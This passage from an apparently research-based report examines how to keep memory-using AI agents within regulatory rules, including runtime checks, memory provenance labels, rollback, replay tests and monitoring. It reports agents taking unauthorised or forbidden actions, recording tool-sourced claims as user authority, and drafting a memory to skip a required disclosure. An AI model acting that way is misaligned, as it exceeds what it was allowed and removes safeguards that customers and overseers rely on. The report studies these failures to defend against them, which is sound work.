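| Shop | 30.8% of changes | 6.9% of changes | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Customer service, five models | at least 33 actions | 0 actions | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Household robot | 0–79% of hazardous tasks, by type | 0% | 58.6% | 54.3% |

The zero for the five models is a result of the design, because the software refuses any action that its 45 rules forbid. Yu and colleagues provide better evidence about coverage, because they measured breaches with a separate, hand-written set of rules. In the shop tasks, 52 of 239 successful conversations contained a breach without checks, compared with 11 of 229 with checks.

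Completion rates changed little in the customer-service tests, and the differences in the table could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues also found no loss of task success on their three benchmarks. The airline agent made far fewer changes to records, 116 instead of 353, but many of the blocked changes would have made the task fail anyway.

Telling the agent why an action was refused helps it complete tasks. When *LEANGUARD*'s software gave no reason, completion fell from 72.7% to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop, and agents often tried the same action again. *Meta-Policy Reflexion* (2025) tested a related combination in AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The agent kept lessons from past failures as advice in its prompt, while a hard filter rejected forbidden actions. This was more reliable than the advice alone. A brokerage agent could similarly learn to show the disclosure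 before first attempting an order, and the filter would still block any order attempted without it.

The checks sometimes blocked actions that the rules allowed. Yu and colleagues examined 109 actions that their checks would have blocked in conversations that had succeeded without them. A language model acting as judge classified 57 of those actions as permitted. In 48 cases, the disagreement was about whether one "yes" from the customer could cover several changes. The researchers also found four clear errors, in which the check stopped a customer with a basic-economy ticket from changing cabin on the same flights. The airline allowed that change, but the check was broader than the policy sentence it was based on.

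Checks written in ordinary code add negligible delay. Yu and colleagues' checks took about 3 microseconds each, and Wang and colleagues' took 1 to 3 milliseconds. When Yu and colleagues had a language model review every change instead, the average conversation took 37.1 seconds, compared with 21.3 seconds with coded checks. The delay the impatient customer will notice comes from checks that ask the user to confirm, which take as long as the user does to answer.

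### A second model as judge

The usual proposal for conditions that need judgement is to have another language model evaluate them. *Sapien* lets a rule contain a condition in plain English and has a model with a narrowly defined job evaluate it. This could work tolerably for a question such as whether a message gives investment advice, if the firm has measured the model's errors on the firm's own messages.

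Rhodes raises the earlier difficulty of deciding which conditions need a judge. In the credit agent's rules, GPT-4o wrongly classified 71% of the conditions that needed judgement as ones that code could settle. Asking several models did not fix this. Four models agreed that code could settle 41 of the 73 conditions, and were wrong about seven. Comparing a coded check with a model's verdicts didn't help either, because the model acting as judge may make the same mistake. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often on regulatory text, but the new agreements were right only 58% of the time.

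Rhodes assumes that software has to do this sorting while the agent works, because a large firm may face thousands of rules. That seems too pessimistic for a firm with a fixed rulebook. A compliance officer could sort 88 rules in a few days and would not have to do it again until one changed.

Human approval is the safer choice for the remainder, if there is little enough for people to review. Suppose the broker's agents send 2,000 messages a day and each takes three minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours a day. If approved wording covers 95% of them, reviewing the other 100 would take five hours, which one person can manage.

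Most of the systems described here check what the agent does but not what it tells the customer, so an agent could place every order correctly and still describe a fund misleadingly. AWS sells a service that uses formal logic to check statements against written rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". A compliance department would also need to know how often the service passes an incorrect response.

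### Inputs, changes and gaps

A coded check is only as reliable as the data it reads. One of the credit agent's rules forbids it to set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. The agent fills in this field itself, so a check that reads it can't confirm that the customer consented. Rhodes would accept a check only if it reads data the agent can't write. For consent, that could be a record from a confirmation screen outside the agent's control.

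Even that record can be wrong. In *LEANGUARD*'s tests, a separate model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect confirmations. A real button would avoid this error but wouldn't show whether the customer had read anything.

When a rule changes, an old check will go on enforcing the old rule. If a firm shortens its disclosure deadline from three business days to two on 1 March, the software has to determine which deadline applies to a conflict that arose on 27 February. Each check therefore needs a version, a starting date and an owner who updates it. Yu and colleagues store the original rulebook sentence with every check, so the owner can find the affected checks when a sentence changes.

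The owner should test the new version before it takes effect. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends tests that cover every rule, along with independently written scenarios. An owner who buys a checking service still has to do this work. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) states that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the rules.

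The hardest errors to notice are rules that never became checks. Yu and colleagues' method produced candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline rulebook and 8 of the 12 sections of the shop's. Of the 40 breaches that remained in the shop tasks, 21 involved two missing clauses, one about where refunds may go and the other about exchanging an item for an identical one. A firm should therefore keep a list of every clause in the rulebook and the check or person that enforces it.

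## Which learned changes need approval, and how to test them

A firm can use a list of its rulebook's clauses to decide when something an agent has learned counts as a change to the system. Supporters of the four approaches disagree about when it does. Counting every saved note would mean assessing thousands a day, but if the firm waits until someone notices different behaviour, the agent may drop a safeguard before anyone has checked.

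It seems more practical to sort items by what they could do. Whoever configures the agent can ask three questions about each new item, in this order, and stop at the first yes:

1. Could it lead the agent to omit, delay or reword a step that the rulebook requires? If so, refuse it.
2. Does it alter a setting that only a particular person may decide, or affect anyone besides this user? If so, hold it until someone with the authority approves.
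3. Could it change which facts or actions the agent puts forward in regulated work? If so, let it take effect, but log it.

If all three answers are no, the item can take effect at once. If an answer is unclear, the firm should treat it as a yes. If the firm refuses a user's item but the user has a valid point, the owner of the rule should change the rule.

No regulator has published such a procedure. The procedure and the treatments in this table are inferences, and the last column lists the regulation or professional rule, if any, that each is based on.

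| Learned item | Treatment | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers short answers | Takes effect at once, except on required wording | None |
| Usually buys the same fund on Fridays | Log | None for filling in a form; Regulation Best Interest if the agent suggests buying again |
| Is fasting for Ramadan | Log; a clinician decides before it affects a dose | FDA device rules, if it alters dosing |
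| Has a high tolerance for risk, judging by dismissed warnings | Hold until the customer confirms it and the broker updates the profile | Regulation Best Interest and SEC rule 17a-3 cover the profile; asking first is inference |
| Uses a higher alert threshold | A clinician approves it within the device's cleared range; beyond that, the maker has to change the device | FDA test for software changes |
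| "24 months is usually acceptable", from one client's negotiation | Hold until that client gives informed consent to its use elsewhere | Model Rule 1.6 |
| Skips the confirmation | Refuse wherever the rulebook requires one | Section 29(a), if securities law requires it; otherwise only the firm's own rules |
| Existing clients need no conflict check | Refuse | Model Rule 1.7 and its comment on procedures |

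The alert threshold is the easiest of these to mistake for a preference. Suppose a glucose monitor wakes a patient whenever blood sugar passes 180 mg/dL, and the patient keeps silencing it. An agent that raised the threshold to 250 would get fewer complaints, but that wouldn't show that 250 was safe for this patient. A clinician might approve the change after reviewing the patient's records.

### Recording what a memory is and who may authorise it

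Memories are easier to sort if the software saves them in a fixed form. Google Cloud's *Memory Profiles* describes typed memory, in which a developer defines the fields that the agent may fill in. In one Google Cloud example, the field for job status accepts only four values, but the field for the user's main goal accepts any text. A goal such as "Never see another warning" would fit in the second field, so typed memory restricts what an agent can learn only if the developer restricts every field that matters.

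*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps free text but divides each memory into a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. An order for oat milk can have the scope "this delivery only", and a preference the user has withdrawn stays on file with the status "retracted". A reviewer can quickly see whether "no need to confirm" came from one remark or many.

The fields helped the agents themselves less. Compared with plain bullet points, they raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about users' preferences by 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points with two models. In tasks with tools, the share of tasks that agents completed on all four attempts was lower with the fields than with plain text (13.1% against 17.3% for one model, 12.8% against 13.6% for the other). Lu and colleagues did not test compliance with rules.

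An agent can also lose track of who said something when it writes a memory. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, wrote pairs of conversations containing the same claim. The user stated the claim in one conversation, while in the other it came from a source such as a tool or the assistant and the user never adopted it. They then had each of seven models write memories under each of seven sets of instructions. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the models recorded some of the claims the user hadn't adopted as facts about the user or standing rules. They did this with 17.8% of those claims on average. They left out another 74%, so about two-thirds of the claims they kept were recorded this way (17.8 / 26.0 ≈ 68%).

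When a model labelled each memory by source, unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and the agent completed about 40% of the authorised tasks with or without the labels. Describing the source in ordinary prose was much less effective. In a separate test that supplied the memories directly, agents still took the forbidden action in 40.5% of cases when the text named the source but had no label.

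Zhan and colleagues label anything the user says as authorised, so "Skip the disclosure" would get the highest label if a brokerage customer said it. They specify that the label can't override a separate requirement to confirm. A broker would need labels that depend on the subject as well as the speaker, because a customer may authorise a purchase but may not waive a legally required disclosure.

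### Memory rules that people can read

In Chen and colleagues' AdaMem, agents revise written rules that a person can easily inspect, such as one to keep a manager's final decisions. The rules' agreement with users' preferences rose from 53.3% to 95.0% over ten weeks when users stated their preferences outright, but reached only 63.3% when the agent had to infer them from corrected answers.

Even a good rule had a limited effect on what the agent stored. With explicit feedback, AdaMem kept out 20.1% of the irrelevant facts that the researchers had planted, compared with 10.9% for a system without such rules. A compliance officer who approved the rule "do not store remarks about skipping warnings" might later find most of those remarks in memory, so the agent still needs to be tested after the rule's text is approved.

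*Decision Context* (2026) reports that agents follow memories written as directives more consistently than corrections written as descriptions. This suggests that storing "go straight to the order" is more dangerous than storing "the user closed ten disclosures quickly", even though both come from the same behaviour. A firm could let agents store observations about mandated steps but not instructions about them.

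### Shared rules and personal rules

The firm's procedures and the user's preferences should at least be stored separately. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes how to attach a shared, read-only store to every session alongside a writable store for each user. The file system rejects any write by the agent to the shared store. Keeping the firm's procedures there stops the agent from editing them, but doesn't make the agent follow them.

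*Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes HiPS, a framework that learns where to draw the line between shared and personal rules for managing memory. It keeps the shared rules and adds personal ones for users whom the shared rules serve poorly. In one benchmark with conversation histories of about 128,000 tokens, accuracy was 62.0% with both kinds of rule and 56.1% without the method for learning personal ones. The effect varied between simulated users, with one gaining 18.6 points and another losing 3.3. The researchers measured how well the agent answered questions about users, but not whether it complied with any requirements.

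HiPS promotes a personal rule to everyone once it has some supporting evidence and at least 60% of the users with personal rules share it. Those users may be a small share of all users. Suppose a broker has 10,000 customers, 500 of them have personal rules, and 300 of those 500 have a rule that shortens the explanation of fees. If the rule also has the supporting evidence, HiPS would shorten the explanation for all 10,000 customers, although only 3% of them have the rule. The broker should have a person decide whether to make that change.

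### From a dismissed disclosure to a tested record

The brokerage customer's case shows how these parts could work together. On 2 March the customer buys $200 of an index fund and closes the risk disclosure in 0.8 seconds. The agent logs the order, which disclosure appeared and how long it stayed open. It doesn't store a preference, because one quick dismissal could have many explanations.

By 30 June the customer has dismissed ten disclosures, and the agent drafts the memory "user skips warnings, go straight to the order". *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that every such draft pass through a validation gate before the agent can store it. In this case, the gate should let the agent log the observation "user skips warnings", with a note that it comes from ten small orders for index funds. It should reject "go straight to the order" because that instruction would remove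 a required step.

The customer's irritation is still worth acting on. Suppose the compliance department has approved a short version of the disclosure for index funds. On 1 July the agent asks whether the customer would like that version, and the customer agrees. The agent can now set a typed "disclosure length" field to "short". The field does not allow "none" as a value.

Before the new memory takes effect, the broker's software runs the agent with the old memory and with the new one on the same five kinds of order:

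- a small purchase of an index fund
- a large purchase of a risky fund
- a purchase of a product that the broker added last week
- three orders in one message
- an order in which the customer writes "just do it"

In every run, the right disclosure must appear before the order goes through. The risky fund is the most important case, because the customer agreed to the short version only for index funds. The broker then keeps a record like this one:

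| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Version | Memory 14, replacing memory 13 |
| Change | Disclosure length from standard to short |
| Evidence | Ten dismissals from 2 March to 30 June; the customer's answer on 1 July |
| Scope | Index funds only |
| Refused | "Go straight to the order" |
| Approval | Compliance approved the field and its values; the customer chose the value |
| Test | 60 runs of each kind of order with the new memory, no missing or wrong disclosure |
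| Environment | Versions of the model, the rulebook and the order software |
| Way back | Restore memory 13 |

The format of this record is also an inference. The nearest regulatory model is the record of material software changes required by RTS 6, the European rule for algorithmic trading. The broker would test each value of the field once for all customers and repeat the tests when the model changed, because running 300 tests for every customer who prefers a shorter disclosure would be excessive.

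### Snapshots, replay and rollback

If an agent leaves out a disclosure, the broker needs to know what the agent remembered at the time. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that some teams have found a "memory diff", which shows what changed in the agent's memory between two turns of a conversation, more useful for diagnosis than ordinary logs. It also recommends regression tests for memory, because without them nobody tracks the risk from changes to the memory system.

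Commercial products already keep the history that such a comparison needs, though not for very long. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes a system that saves a revision at every change and keeps it for 365 days by default. After someone deletes a memory, its revisions remain available for at most 48 hours, and developers can switch revisions off. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, but it keeps recent versions of memories still in use for longer. A broker whose customer complains after two years might find that the relevant version has expired, so it should export the history to its own records.

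Both products restore one memory at a time. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write, which is useful when several notes have changed together. The researchers tested whether an agent could answer questions as if later events had never happened. On one benchmark, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.1% with the old snapshot restored, but 2.3% when the memory was left unchanged and the model was told to ignore the later information. Telling an agent to ignore a bad note is therefore a poor substitute for removing it.

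Users can ask ChronoMem for a rollback in plain language, but on the same benchmark ChronoMem chose exactly the right version only 20.5% of the time, so staff should pick the version by its number. ChronoMem also discards later versions after a rollback, but a regulated firm would want to keep them as evidence of what went wrong.

Removing a bad memory may not remove its effects, because the agent may have based other notes on it. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces which later notes and decisions depended on the faulty memory, keeps those with independent support and redoes the rest. In 150 test cases, it corrected the failed answer 85.3% of the time, against 77.3% when a language model judged what to repair. But the failure came back in 26.6% of cases with this method and in 12.1% with the language model. The method also requires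 the agent to have logged which memories it used, and someone to have identified the faulty one. Repairing the memory can't cancel a completed trade, so if a customer bought a risky fund without seeing the disclosure, the broker also has to address the sale with the customer.

The broker can then turn the incident into a regression test. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records each model and tool call, then replays some calls from the recording while running others live. In one example, a request for about $1,000 of stock led the agent to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The replay sends the agent's mistaken order to the corrected order software and checks that the software rejects it. In all six incidents studied, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the corrected code, and the tests caught every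 change that let the recorded unsafe action through.

All six incidents used simulated model calls, and each recording covers only one input. Adaptive agents are also harder to test by replay, because reusing the model's recorded responses can show that a runtime check works but not what the model would do with a different memory. To test that, the broker has to run the model itself, many times, because its output varies.

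### Thirty million test runs

How many runs are enough depends on how rare the breaches have to be. If each run independently has a probability p of a breach, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

After n runs without a breach, the upper limit is therefore about 3/n. For the 300 runs in the brokerage record, it is 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the broker needs about 3,000 runs without a breach, or about 4,700 in total if one contains a breach. The zero in Zhan and colleagues' test of labels comes from 350 cases, so the upper limit is about 0.9%. The true uncertainty is greater because they built the cases from only 50 conversations.

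These figures assume that the test runs resemble the cases the agent will meet. Repeating five kinds of order 600 times each would provide a lot of evidence about how the agent handles those five, but very little about how it handles other kinds.

Now suppose that 10,000 customers each have a different memory. Testing every version to the same standard takes

10,000 × 3,000 = 30,000,000 runs

If each run lasts 21 seconds, about the average for Yu and colleagues' simulated conversations with coded checks, the 30 million runs would take one agent 20 years, or 1,000 agents in parallel about a week. At an assumed 5 cents a run, they would cost $1.5 million. A large broker could afford to do this once, but the results for a customer stop being valid when the agent's memory of that customer changes. If each agent saves ten notes a year and the broker retests after each one, it needs 300 million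 runs a year, costing $15 million.

Even then, some agents that breach the rule would pass. If 200 of the 10,000 agents breached it once in 1,000 cases on average, about ten of them would complete 3,000 runs without a breach.

### What cheaper methods leave unproved

The most economical way to avoid these runs is to prove that the procedure does not depend on memory. Write R(o, m) for the steps that the order software requires for order o when the agent has memory m. The broker has to show that, for any two memories m and m′,

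R(o, m) = R(o, m′)

The simplest way to keep an agent's memory from affecting disclosures is to give the code that decides on them no access to that memory. Engineers can then test the code once for all 10,000 customers. The code must take the type of fund from the broker's product list, because an agent with the note "this customer only buys safe funds" might enter the wrong type. This does not prove that the rule is correct, or that the agent won't tell the customer that the disclosure is a formality.

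Steps that need judgement, such as describing a fund fairly, can't have this kind of proof, because the model that performs them also reads the memory. The broker could instead test a random sample of memories. Suppose it tests 3,000 of the 10,000 agents once each and finds no breach. That would be good evidence about the average customer, but weak evidence about any particular customer. If eight agents always misdescribed the fund, the chance that the sample missed all eight would be about 6% (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058).

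Testing with extreme profiles is a better way to find such agents. The broker could write 50 memories that seem likely to cause trouble, including several notes that are harmless separately, and run each 3,000 times. That takes 150,000 runs, or 0.5% of the full number. It doesn't prove that the testers thought of the worst memories. In Dabas and colleagues' experiments, notes about a user's private habits affected behavior in professional settings. Few testers would think to include a customer who skims novels.

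Monitoring covers the memories that customers actually have. If each of the 10,000 customers places two orders a month, software can check all 240,000 orders a year for a missing disclosure and find even a single affected customer. But it finds the breach only after the order is placed, unless it can also block orders. For steps that need judgement, someone also has to read the conversations, which limits how many the broker can check. Monitoring also can't establish that the breach rate is low for one customer, because at two orders a month it would take 125 years to observe 3,000 orders.
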